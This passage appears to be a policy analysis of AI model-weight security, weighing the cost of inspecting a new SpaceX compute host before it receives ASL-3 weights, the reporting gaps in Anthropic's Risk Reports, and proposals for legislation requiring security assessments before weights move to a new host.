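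Requiring evidence for each host would cause the longest delay, which would hurt the developer most when it was short of computing power. At the full price of $1.25 billion a month, three months of checks on an idle SpaceX data centre would cost $3.75 billion. The developer can avoid much of this cost by starting the checks before it signs and by first using the new machines for work that doesn't involve sensitive weights. It could also finish the inspection during a period of reduced fees, like the one in May and June when SpaceX charged less while capacity was growing.

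Anthropic's current reporting rules would not reveal a new host quickly. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report may leave out up to 30 days before publication. A host that received weights the day after one report's coverage ended could hold them for about seven months before Anthropic had to publish a report covering that period. Anthropic also publishes updates between reports, but only a new model triggers them. Requiring an update whenever a company first receives the weights of an ASL-3 model would be a sensible addition.

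Mathur reports that Amodei's proposals for legislation would make developers assess security before they train a frontier model or use it internally. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei offers these proposals as a minimum. Lawmakers could also require the assessment before a developer sends an existing model to a new host, since moving the weights to a rival's building can change the risk of theft as much as training a better model does.
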